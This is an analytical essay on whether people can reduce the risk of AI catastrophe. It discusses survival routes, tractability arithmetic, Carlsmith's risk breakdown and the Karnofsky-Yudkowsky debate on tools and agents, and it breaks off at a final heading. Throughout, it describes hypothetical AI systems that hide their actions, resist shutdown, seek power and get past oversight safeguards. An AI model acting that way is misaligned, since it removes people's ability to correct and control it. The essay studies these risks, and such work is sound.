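# Can anyone change the probability of an AI catastrophe?

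## What it means to change the odds, and why worry is said to depend on it

Many AI researchers, including some who run AI companies, think that future systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity. People have argued for years about how likely that is. They have paid less attention to whether anyone can make it less likely, although most of the case for spending money, careers or political effort on the danger assumes that someone can.

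Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built it yet, but the leading companies are trying, and some of their heads expect it soon. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a summit in India in 2026 that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028 (*Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). One route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better one, which helps to build a better one still. If that happens quickly, people will have little time to correct mistakes.

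Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. It is hard partly because developers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. They train it on large amounts of data and reward some of its outputs, and what it learns can differ from what they meant to teach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a panel of experts, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. This error is harmless in a game, but the fear is that the same gap could appear in a system that can plan for months, hide what it is doing and resist shutdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence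 (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

An AI catastrophe can mean human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or mass death caused by AI, and writers do not always say which. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it focuses on systems that actively undermine control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes cases in which people passively cede control. Permanent loss of control does not always mean extinction, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out, though it would probably make the future irreversibly worse.

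Estimates vary even for the same event. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Loss of control*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave an average of 3% for extinction by 2100 and practised forecasters gave 0.38%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10% to 20%, calls such numbers gut feeling in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). So anyone trying to lower the odds does not know what they are to begin with.

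### An argument in five steps

In 2015 a commenter asked the blogger Scott Alexander for the short version of the case for taking AI risk seriously. He answered roughly as follows.

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually build AI as capable as a human.
2. Progress will continue past that point, to AI far above the human level.
3. Such AI will in time overpower humanity so completely that human survival will depend on its goals fitting ours.
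4. People can do useful research now that improves the chance of getting those goals right.
5. Since they can start now, they probably should, because it would be unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

Alexander was more than 95% confident in each of the first three claims and about 50% confident in each of the last two. These figures, which Alexander did not combine, imply that the first three claims have at least an 85% chance of all being true, however they depend on one another. Including the fourth claim, that useful research is possible now, roughly halves that to about 43%. If the last 50% is the confidence that one should start now given that useful research is possible, the chance that all five claims are true is a little over 20%. Nearly all of the doubt concerns what people can do about the danger, rather than the danger itself.

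Alexander's readers saw it the same way. Hardly anyone seriously disputed the steps about where AI was heading, but many thought there was no point in worrying yet, and a dispute began over whether 2015 was too early. Alexander replied that the first task was to work out what kind of problem alignment is, and that this did not require knowing how the eventual machines would be built.

The readers' complaint rests on a plausible-sounding premise that people seldom state: worrying about a risk is useful only if one can influence it. Whether that is true depends on what one means by worry.

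### Worry with and without influence

First, when worry motivates action, its value does depend on whether the action can change the odds. If fear of AI makes somebody change career or give away savings, the fear is worth whatever the new career or the money achieves. If that is nothing, the person has lost the old career or the savings, along with some peace of mind, for no benefit, and if the new career or the money does harm, the result is even worse.

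But worry can also be a fitting response to a danger we can't influence. A passenger who learns that the plane has a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing cannot repair the engines, but is still right to be afraid. It would be a mistake to reason from "I can't fix it" to "it's probably fine". I suspect this inference is common in arguments about AI, though people rarely make it openly. The reverse mistake is to infer from the size of a danger that a remedy would work. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen concede that such warnings are impossible to validate. Even if every word is correct, his statement is testimony about the size of the danger, not about whether any particular remedy would work.

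Worry can also be a reason to find out whether anything can be done. The premise that worry depends on being able to change the odds gets the order wrong here, because it requires proof of influence before anyone has looked for it.

The confusion comes from treating "we do not yet know how to help" as "we know that nothing helps". Suppose a donor thinks there is one chance in twenty that a certain research programme would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, and that a cheap pilot study would show whether it does. The donor does not yet know of anything that works. Yet paying for the pilot, and for the full programme if the pilot succeeds, offers a one-in-twenty chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point, which amounts to one chance in 2,000 of averting the catastrophe. If the donor knew that nothing helps, the one in twenty would be zero and the pilot would be worthless. Economists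 call the benefit of such a pilot the value of information. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* makes the general point that a problem nobody has worked on could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think.

This argument has limits. Researchers cannot test a superintelligence that does not exist, so early research will give partial and possibly misleading answers. The argument also weakens as attempts fail, because each serious failure is some evidence that the next attempt will fail too. After enough failures, it is no longer fair to say "we don't know yet".

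Still, one can favour monitoring and research without being sure that the danger is real or that it can be prevented. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible but still recommends both, partly because better measurement protects against overreaction as well as inaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act on thin evidence may choose useless or even harmful policies, while those who wait for better evidence may leave society exposed. Alexander had a more specific reason for not waiting, which was that a method that keeps weak systems under control might fail suddenly on strong ones, so that experience with the weak systems would give people false reassurance.

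### Tractability

A problem's tractability is how much a given amount of extra effort would help solve it. For AI risk, that means how much the effort would lower the probability of catastrophe. The term comes from a framework used by effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They compare causes by tractability, importance (how much good it would do to solve the whole problem), and neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it). 80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", and it measures solvability as the fraction of the remaining problem that would be solved if direct work on it doubled.

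The three factors multiply, because the units cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Let V be the value of solving the whole problem, R the resources already devoted to it, and p(R) the share of the problem that those resources solve. One more dollar is worth V × p′(R), where p′(R) is the rate at which the share rises with spending. Multiplying and dividing by R gives V × [R × p′(R)] × (1/R), whose three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order.

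Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, so that solving the whole problem would lower it by ten percentage points. Suppose also that the world spends $100 million a year on the problem, and that doubling the effort would solve 1% of it. An extra $1 million would increase spending by 1%, solve roughly 0.01% of the problem, and lower the risk by about one in 100,000. If the world already spent $1 billion, the same $1 million would lower the risk by only about one in a million. If doubling the effort solved nothing, the extra money would not lower the risk at all, however important or neglected the problem was.

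Real numbers are harder to find. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires predicting the future. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability*, an introduction to the scheme, describes it as an equation that very few people try to solve. *Evaluation frameworks* adds that the factors are only a proxy for the true marginal effect of one's own effort.

Anyone who scores AI risk with 80,000 Hours' table has to assume that people can influence it, which the sceptic disputes. 80,000 Hours rates each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying. The lowest solvability score, 0, means that doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of the problem. There is no score for a problem that effort doesn't help or makes worse. This is not a great fault in a tool for ranking causes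 that people already think promising, and the accompanying text allows that for some problems there may be very little anyone can do.

In *Loss of control*, 80,000 Hours says it is optimistic that work on the problem can lower the risk, and it points to a long list of technical and political approaches. The list shows that people have ideas, which is some reason to think the problem isn't hopeless, but it doesn't show that the ideas lower the risk. The guide also cites a 2023 survey in which most AI researchers rated alignment as harder or much harder than other problems in their field. 80,000 Hours falls back on the argument that the stakes justify the work even if success is unlikely. That may well be right, but it assumes that the chance of success is low rather than zero, which is the point in dispute.

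Catastrophic AI risk is less neglected than it was in 2022. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on it that year and now puts the number at a few thousand. Each newcomer now increases the workforce by a smaller proportion, so, other things equal, a newcomer today should expect to do perhaps a tenth as much good as one in 2022.

### Points, proportions and odds

If a risk starts at 10%, "cutting the risk by 10%" can mean lowering it to 9%, a relative reduction of 10%, or to zero, a reduction of ten percentage points. Odds are a third measure, which compares the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A 90% chance of survival is odds of 9 to 1 in favour. The measures give different results when one compares the same small improvement in a fairly safe world and in a very dangerous one.

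| | Risk falls from 10% to 9% | Risk falls from 90% to 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in percentage points | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reduction in the risk | 10% | about 1.1% |
| Relative increase in the chance of survival | about 1.1% | 10% |
| Odds of survival before | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Odds of survival after | about 10.1 to 1 | about 1.1 to 9 |
| Improvement in those odds | about 12% | about 11% |

For someone who cares about expected lives, only the top row matters, and there the two cases are equal because in each, one world in a hundred survives that would otherwise have perished. The relative reduction makes the work in the dangerous world look nearly pointless and the relative gain in survival makes it look impressive, but neither is a good guide to its value.

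The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity is very likely doomed, has proposed that people aim to raise the logarithm of the odds of survival, and he calls such progress "dignity". *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* presents this as a way out of a trap for people who believe that nothing they do can make survival likely. They could change their psychology, which is hard, or change their beliefs, which is the trick called hope. Yudkowsky instead changes the goal, so that people can still achieve something even when the situation looks hopeless.

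The new goal has a drawback when the chance of survival is very low or very high. Doubling even odds of survival raises the chance from 50% to about 67%, a gain of 17 points, but doubling the odds when the chance is 0.1% adds only about a tenth of a point. The two gains are equal on the logarithmic measure, which makes it better as encouragement than as a guide to where effort does most good. Some doubt that it encourages people either. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise those odds, but objects that a framing its writer finds demotivating and depressing is a poor way to do it. If that is right, people's beliefs about whether anyone can change the odds also affect the odds a little.

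### Everyone and no one

Two extreme positions on how much influence people have over the risk seem to contradict each other. One is that humanity has total influence, because people make AI and could all decline to make it. The other is that people have none, because no single actor can stop the rest.

A group can control a risk that no member can change much alone. Suppose ten developers could each build an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe by itself. If all ten hold back, the danger is gone, but if only one does, the danger is almost unchanged. Whether anyone can change the odds therefore depends on whether "anyone" means one developer or all ten acting together.

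An individual mostly acts through other people. Anthropic can replace Coxon, so the resignation by itself may have changed little inside the company. But Hubinger and another senior colleague, Samuel Marks, agreed with Coxon's post on the social network X, and VandeHei and Allen urged Congress to pay attention to it. If Coxon changed the odds at all, it was probably through the people the post reached.

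An organisation decides what it builds, how it tests its systems and when it releases them, but it cannot make those decisions for its rivals. VandeHei and Allen describe the dilemma this creates for AI companies, which risk falling behind if they slow down and losing control if they press ahead. A company may even speed up in good faith because it thinks a competitor's plans are more dangerous than its own.

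A state can regulate every company on its territory but has much less control over those abroad. That is why Altman compares the oversight AI needs to the role of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works across borders.

Nothing in physics prevents humanity from refusing to build superintelligence, but humanity has no way to decide as a single person does. Proposals that nobody build it are attempts to create a way to make that choice. Until one exists, "we could all just stop" describes a possible outcome but not how to reach it. Passive loss of control could also happen without a collective decision, if many people each handed a little more over to machines and nobody chose the combined result.

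Some statements also look confused unless the levels are kept apart. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called the coming passage through powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable" while pressing for quick action to prevent civilisation-level damage. These positions are compatible because one company can have some control over a technology's consequences even if it can't control whether the technology arrives.

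An intervention is an act by which a person, organisation or state tries to lower the probability of catastrophe. Five questions help to judge whether an intervention succeeded.

1. Who acted? An act that is futile for one researcher may be decisive for a government.
2. What changed? Money spent, papers published and promises made are not yet changes in risk, and somebody has to trace the path from one to the other.
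3. Would it have changed anyway? The difference between what happened and what would have happened without the intervention is its counterfactual effect. If a rival would have made the same discovery a month later, the effect is a month.
4. Could the effect have been harmful? An intervention backfires when it raises the risk that it was meant to lower, for instance by hastening a race or by making people feel safer than they are.
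5. Does it bear on superintelligence, or only on today's systems? Many current training methods rely on people judging a model's outputs, and they may break down once the outputs are too advanced for people to judge.

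## Four routes to survival, and what work on each could change

An intervention lowers the risk of catastrophe only if it makes some way of surviving more likely, so it helps to know what the ways are. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), describe four. The three philosophers start from a short argument that AI will destroy humanity:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
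2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If humanity survives, at least one premise is false, and each could be false for two main reasons. Science may stall before AI becomes extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. The authors call these a technical plateau and a cultural plateau. If extremely powerful systems arrive, their goals may keep them from destroying us (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

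"Extremely powerful" here means able to threaten humanity's survival. This may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems running the economy and the weapons might be enough. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems rule but people keep considerable freedom in their own lives, although other writers would call that a permanent loss of control. The time frame is a few thousand years, so a route that works for a century and then fails does not count as survival.

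The paper focuses on how humanity could survive AI, rather than how AI could destroy it, to shift the burden of proof. Any detailed story about the outcome sounds speculative, whether AI kills everyone or everyone lives.

### What could block each route

Some people expect a technical plateau because they doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising. Others think larger language models will never learn to plan, or will run out of human text to learn from. Cappelen and colleagues answer that recursive self-improvement could carry AI past the human level, and that performance has so far risen predictably with computing power. They add that the doubts about language models concern only the next few decades, whereas a plateau would have to last for millennia.

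A ban has to overcome disagreement about whether AI threatens humanity at all, and the strong temptation to build something so useful. Even governments and companies that agree about the danger are in a race where the winner would keep much of the reward and everyone would share the risk. Delay makes a ban harder, because people will come to depend on AI. A ban would also have to last. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and Three Mile Island made nuclear reactors harder to build, but no such restraint has yet lasted a thousand years. Some dangerous technologies aren't banned at all, such as cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

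For people to survive through alignment, an AI system only needs to have no reason to destroy them. It doesn't have to care about them. The authors doubt that even this will be easy to achieve. Companies want AI workers that promote one firm's interests against another's, so the systems' goals will conflict with those of some humans. Whatever its other goals, a system will also compete with people for resources and may resist their control. Building a harmless, indifferent system wouldn't end the danger either, because if it flew off into space and left everyone alone, its makers would go back to work on one they could use.

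Svarc (2025) objects in *Defending Alignment* that conflict does not entail destruction. States favour some people over others and seek power, but nobody concludes from this alone that they will wipe out humanity. A parent wants some money and influence for the children's sake, but not unlimited amounts by any means. An argument that AI systems will destroy us would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, seeking power is a system's best option even when doing so destroys humanity. In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the general point but note that states hold back partly because their rivals can hurt them, and people may have no way to hurt a superintelligence. If Svarc is right, alignment researchers have an easier task, because they can leave a system with some desire for power as long as they keep that desire limited.

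Oversight has to be nearly perfect because small risks add up. If it has a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 years is about 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require an annual risk of no more than about one in 20,000. Yet every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. AI might help improve the safeguards, but the authors expect danger to outpace safety at times, and one such period could be enough for a catastrophe. They also expect developers to use up any margin of safety by making their systems more powerful.

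### Which interventions count

| Route | Interventions that could make it more likely | Who could carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | None | Nobody |
| Ban | Treaties, taboos against the research, monitoring or restricting advanced chips, campaigns that turn accidents into support for a ban | Governments acting together, chip makers, campaigners |
| Alignment | Research on giving systems the intended goals, treating AI systems as partners and granting them rights, space industry to ease competition for resources | AI companies, researchers, legislators |
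| Oversight | Capability tests, lie detectors for AI, limits on what systems may do or access, audits, shutdown mechanisms | AI companies, outside testers, regulators |

A technical plateau would prevent extremely powerful AI without anyone having to stop it, but whether one happens is mostly luck, because nobody can make the science harder. People could stall the research by withholding money and talent, but that would be closer to a ban. For anyone who expects a technical plateau, the authors recommend working on lesser harms, such as misinformation.

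Work on one route can depend on another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that technical methods for keeping AI systems open to shutdown sometimes carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make the system much less capable. A company that uses these methods while its rivals don't may lose customers. A good oversight tool may therefore do little until governments make everyone use it.

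Some useful work fits none of the four routes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes preserving the means of recovery among its preventive measures, since people may be able to rebuild after a disaster they failed to stop.

### Accidents as an opportunity

Preventing accidents may make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safeguard stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means using any accident or near miss to push for a ban on the dangerous research.

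The scenario shows that a safeguard can backfire, but it depends on special assumptions. The public has to be willing to ban AI after losing a city but not after nearly losing one. The authors think near misses might be enough to prompt a ban. They do not conclude that people should let every accident happen, since preventing one would avoid real harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that a regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope of a useful disaster treats the victims merely as a means of saving others. A regulator who keeps them weak only to promote growth may escape that charge, but then humanity must rely on luck for an accident big enough to cause a ban and small enough to survive. Cappelen and colleagues, answering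 other critics, say that they support using accidents, not causing or allowing them. This is a fair defence of campaigning after an accident, but a less convincing one of their suggestion that people who favour this strategy may have reason to prefer liability after harm to licensing before release. Part of liability's appeal to them would be that it prevents fewer accidents.

Those other critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, would use the unrest that rapid automation may cause to build support for a ban. The authors reply that they know of no case in which such unrest permanently stopped a technology. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. Unrest in one country also puts little pressure on another, and AI becomes harder to remove as an economy relies on it more.

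Vredenburgh doubts that calm reflection will produce a ban either. Politicians might appeal to the precautionary principle, which is roughly the principle of avoiding policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. But what it rules out depends on what they count as one policy. Suppose they would forbid anything with a 1% chance of causing extinction, and each new AI system adds a 0.01% chance. Each system would be allowed, but a thousand of them together would carry a risk of about 9.5%.

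### Damage that builds up slowly

Vredenburgh also questions whether a technical plateau would make anyone safe. Some risks are decisive, like a nuclear war that a few people could start, while others accumulate, as when banks gradually become so fragile and entangled that one shock causes a financial crisis. Widespread use of AI could weaken governments, markets and armies in the same gradual way even if the technology stopped improving. People could therefore still work on measuring this fragility during a plateau, and Vredenburgh suggests using something like the stress tests that central banks use to see how lenders would cope with a sudden shock.

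Cappelen and colleagues reply that if progress stalls only after AI is able to cause extinction, even over hundreds of years, it has stalled too late to count as a technical plateau. This keeps their scheme consistent but makes the plateau route less likely, because progress has to stall earlier. They concede another of Vredenburgh's points, that their definition leaves out a future in which people survive with miserable lives, but they doubt that it would change much. AI systems that took enough resources to reduce people to subsistence would, they argue, have the same motive to take the rest.

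### What ten percentage points buy

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four routes to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. AI destroys humanity only if every slice fails. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ be the chances that a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight succeed, each given that the earlier ones have failed. Then

P(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

The authors try out several sets of numbers, mainly to illustrate the method.

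| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of the chance that each route fails differ only by a factor of nine. The paper rejects the strong optimist's numbers and puts the risk at about 5% or more. To get below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must also give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of working. It is unclear whether anyone can estimate such chances reliably, but the formula helps show how much an improvement would reduce the risk.

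Suppose some work raises one route's chance of success by ten percentage points. For the moderate optimist, raising the chance from 50% to 60% lowers the probability of doom from 6.25% to 5%, a gain of 1.25 points. For the pessimist, raising it from 10% to 20% lowers the probability of doom from about 65.6% to 58.3%, a gain of 7.3 points. The pessimist gains more because a route makes a difference only if the other three fail. The probability of that is 12.5% for the moderate optimist and 72.9% for the pessimist, and the gain is a tenth of that probability.

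So a low chance of survival isn't in itself a reason to give up. But raising a route's chance by ten points may be much harder when it starts at 10%, because that means doubling it. If the work instead raises one route's chance by a fifth, the pessimist's estimate for that route goes from 10% to 12%, and their overall chance of survival rises by only about 1.5 points, not much more than the moderate optimist's.

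When some routes are more likely to succeed than others, adding ten percentage points to the most likely one lowers the chance of doom the most. On the alignment fan's estimates, raising the chance of alignment from 50% to 60% would lower doom by 4.3 points, while raising the chance of a ban from 20% to 30% would lower it by only 2.7. Working on a ban might still be the better choice if its ten points were easier to gain.

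### When the routes fail together

The formula requires the chance that each route works *after the earlier ones have failed*. It is easy to mistakenly use the route's overall chance of working instead, and the error can be large.

In a simple example, the world is equally likely to be easy, where each route works 90% of the time, or hard, where each works 10% of the time. All four routes fail 0.01% of the time in the easy world and 65.6% of the time in the hard one, so the chance of doom is the average, about 33%. Treating the routes as independent, each with a 50% chance of working, would give only 6.25%. Each failure is evidence that the world is hard, so the chances of success to put into the formula, each assuming the earlier routes failed, are 50%, 18%, 11% and 10%. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, the last three would add nothing to the first, and the chance of doom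 would be 50%.

There are reasons to expect safeguards to fail together. Cappelen and colleagues note that AI systems in conflict with people would be both hard to align and hard to oversee. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions relying on the same models or infrastructure may fail at the same time. A second safeguard built on the same AI model as the first may therefore add much less protection than its own test results suggest.

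This also changes which work is valuable. In the two-world example, raising one route from 10% to 20% in the hard world lowers the probability of doom by about 3.6 percentage points. Raising one from 90% to 100% in the easy world lowers it by only 0.005 points, because the other routes would almost always have saved humanity anyway. A method that works only if alignment is easy could therefore look impressive but barely change the probability of catastrophe.

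An intervention can also strengthen one route while weakening another. Suppose each of the four routes starts with a 50% chance of success, so the probability of doom is 6.25%. Better safeguards then raise the chance for oversight to 60% but prevent accidents that might have led to a ban. If the chance of a ban falls to 37.5% as a result, the probability of doom is still 6.25%. If the chance of a ban falls further, the safeguards have made doom more likely.

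### Carlsmith's six factors

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had earlier estimated the risk that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause a catastrophe by 2070. He listed the things that must go wrong for this to happen and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
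| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power in unintended ways but looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
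| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5.1%, but it ranged from about 1% to 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are now mostly of historical interest. A reader who takes the first two steps as certain and keeps his estimates for the other four gets 9.9%.

If the other factors stay the same, halving any one factor halves the product, to about 2.6%, whether researchers halve the third by making alignment easier or governments halve the fifth by responding better to a disaster. But changing one factor may change others. Suppose research solves alignment in the easier half of the cases where it would have been hard. The third factor falls from 40% to 20%, but the remaining cases are the worst ones, and in those the chance that damage grows into disempowerment might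 be 55% rather than 40%. The product would then fall only to 3.5%, which is about two-thirds of the reduction expected if the other factors had stayed the same.

Carlsmith warned that people may not fully adjust their later estimates to the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), which turns his argument into an interactive model, gives the relevant formula for two uncertain quantities x and y:

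E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

E means the average, and the covariance, cov, is positive when x and y tend to be high together. Suppose the third and fifth factors are both 20% in a fortunate world and both 60% in an unfortunate one, and that the two worlds are equally likely. Each factor averages 40%, but their product averages 20% instead of the 16% it would be if they were independent. This raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%. The interactive model treats the factors as independent, although its makers say they probably aren't.

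The two methods tend to err in opposite directions. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the survival stories may leave out a way of surviving, such as many aligned AI systems restraining the misaligned ones, so the formula based on them gives an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that the overestimate is large. Carlsmith says his product is a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's breakdown of the problem may bias people towards low estimates, because it focuses on how to avoid catastrophe rather than how to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

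Nate Soares, another critic of Carlsmith's approach, thinks that many things must go *right* for humanity to survive. This reverses the arithmetic of the layers. If survival needs four things and each has a 50% chance, raising one to 60% adds 1.25 points to the chance of survival. If each has a 90% chance, raising one to 100% adds 7.3 points. So work on one requirement helps most when the others are likely to be met.

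Both pictures may be partly right, because the four routes are alternatives but each has several requirements. A ban needs leaders who believe that AI is extremely dangerous, think the danger outweighs the benefits, and can coordinate with their rivals. A campaign that only convinces leaders of the danger may not improve the odds of survival until the other two requirements are met.

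## The Singularity Institute: could a small research group lower the risk?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence tried to make alignment, one of the four routes, more likely to succeed. It aimed to work out the theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning a superintelligence whose goals are good for people, before anyone built an unfriendly one. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000, long before any company was close to building powerful AI, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It was small, with a budget of about $540,000 in 2009.

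In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Karnofsky thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for donors, but that the institute would probably not reduce that risk and might increase it. Parts of his appraisal can now be checked against later events.

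### How much could a theory help?

Karnofsky imagined that the institute had succeeded in producing a formal argument that its AI's goals were safe, that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument, and that the institute then switched the AI on. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might not capture what the programmers meant. What they meant might also be terrible. Or the goals might be fine but the AI's model of the world wrong, in a way that shows up only after it has begun to change things. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers have practised such proofs for decades and still make these mistakes. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them.

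In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) asked how Karnofsky could know this. He argued that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so, and that it is odd to be confident in advance that 100 able people will all miss something. He agreed that a proof alone would not make anyone safe, since most plausible-looking goals that one could prove stable would kill everybody. He thought the hard part was choosing what to prove. His reply shows that the 90% figure had little support, but not that it was too high.

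Even if the figure is right, it is a weak argument against the research. The institute believed, roughly, that a superintelligent agent built without any theory was certain to be disastrous. If so, a theory that lowered the chance of disaster to 90% would prevent disaster in one in ten of the cases where somebody used it, which is an enormous benefit. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director at the time, similarly replied that Friendly AI might be too hard for the best researchers alive, but that not trying would be worse. Karnofsky's objection therefore works only if there is a safer alternative, and he thought there was one.

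### Tools and agents

Karnofsky proposed building "tools" rather than "agents". Both calculate which action would best serve some purpose. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the calculation and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but it does not drive the car, and misleading the driver would serve no purpose. Karnofsky believed that practically all software could run this way. A highly intelligent tool could also help people design a safe agent, because they could inspect the tool's reasoning and test a proposed goal before giving it to an agent. Earlier work on Friendliness would then be obsolete.

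This was why he thought the institute might do harm. The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent and was preparing to build one. He argued that if its theory affected the risk of extinction at all, it would raise that risk by encouraging the more dangerous design. He thought it far more likely that the theory would have no effect, and compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Some people had told him that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power. He replied that anyone so reckless was unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the way to address that danger was through security measures.

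Yudkowsky denied that tools were simple. "Show the user the best plan" is easy to say in English, but a programmer has to turn it into something like "bring the user's beliefs closer to the truth", and a powerful machine may do that in unwelcome ways. In an example from one of his readers, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. People may also be unable to check the machine's advice, such as a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer. Designing a safe tool would therefore take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent, and the institute was trying to gather people who had it.

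He also doubted that software normally waits for human approval before acting. A car adjusts its fuel mix automatically, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, because human advice is often too slow to be useful. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent.

In the comments below the reply, Karnofsky proposed a way to safely use a practical version of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power. The programmers could make the program print its plan instead of acting, question it about the consequences, adjust the program until its plan looked safe, and carry out the plan by other means. After many good results they could automate more. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would know what the program's internal predictions referred to, since it might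 model the world in terms no human would recognise. AIXI can also pursue only goals about its own sensory input. Nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world, even one as simple as making a certain pattern in a toy universe. Karnofsky wanted people to learn safety by experiment, but Yudkowsky thought they needed some theory to make sense of the experiments.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were each partly right. The large language models of the early 2020s had very broad knowledge but mostly answered questions and left any action to the user, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture. Companies then connected the models to web browsers, files and programming tools, and by 2026 they were selling agents that work for hours with little supervision. They did this largely for the reason Yudkowsky gave, that a person who has to approve every step slows the work down. Developers also can't simply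 read a neural network's reasoning, as Karnofsky had hoped they could. By 2016 he doubted this himself, and wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that modern methods seemed to make such transparency extremely hard. He added that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, might make agents easier to build than tools.

There is little sign that the institute's theory caused the move to agents, which commercial demand would probably have produced anyway. Karnofsky's guess that the theory would prove irrelevant looks more accurate than his guess that it would do harm. Companies now train large networks on data and feedback, and they make little use of the institute's mathematics of goals.

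### Giving on a tiny chance

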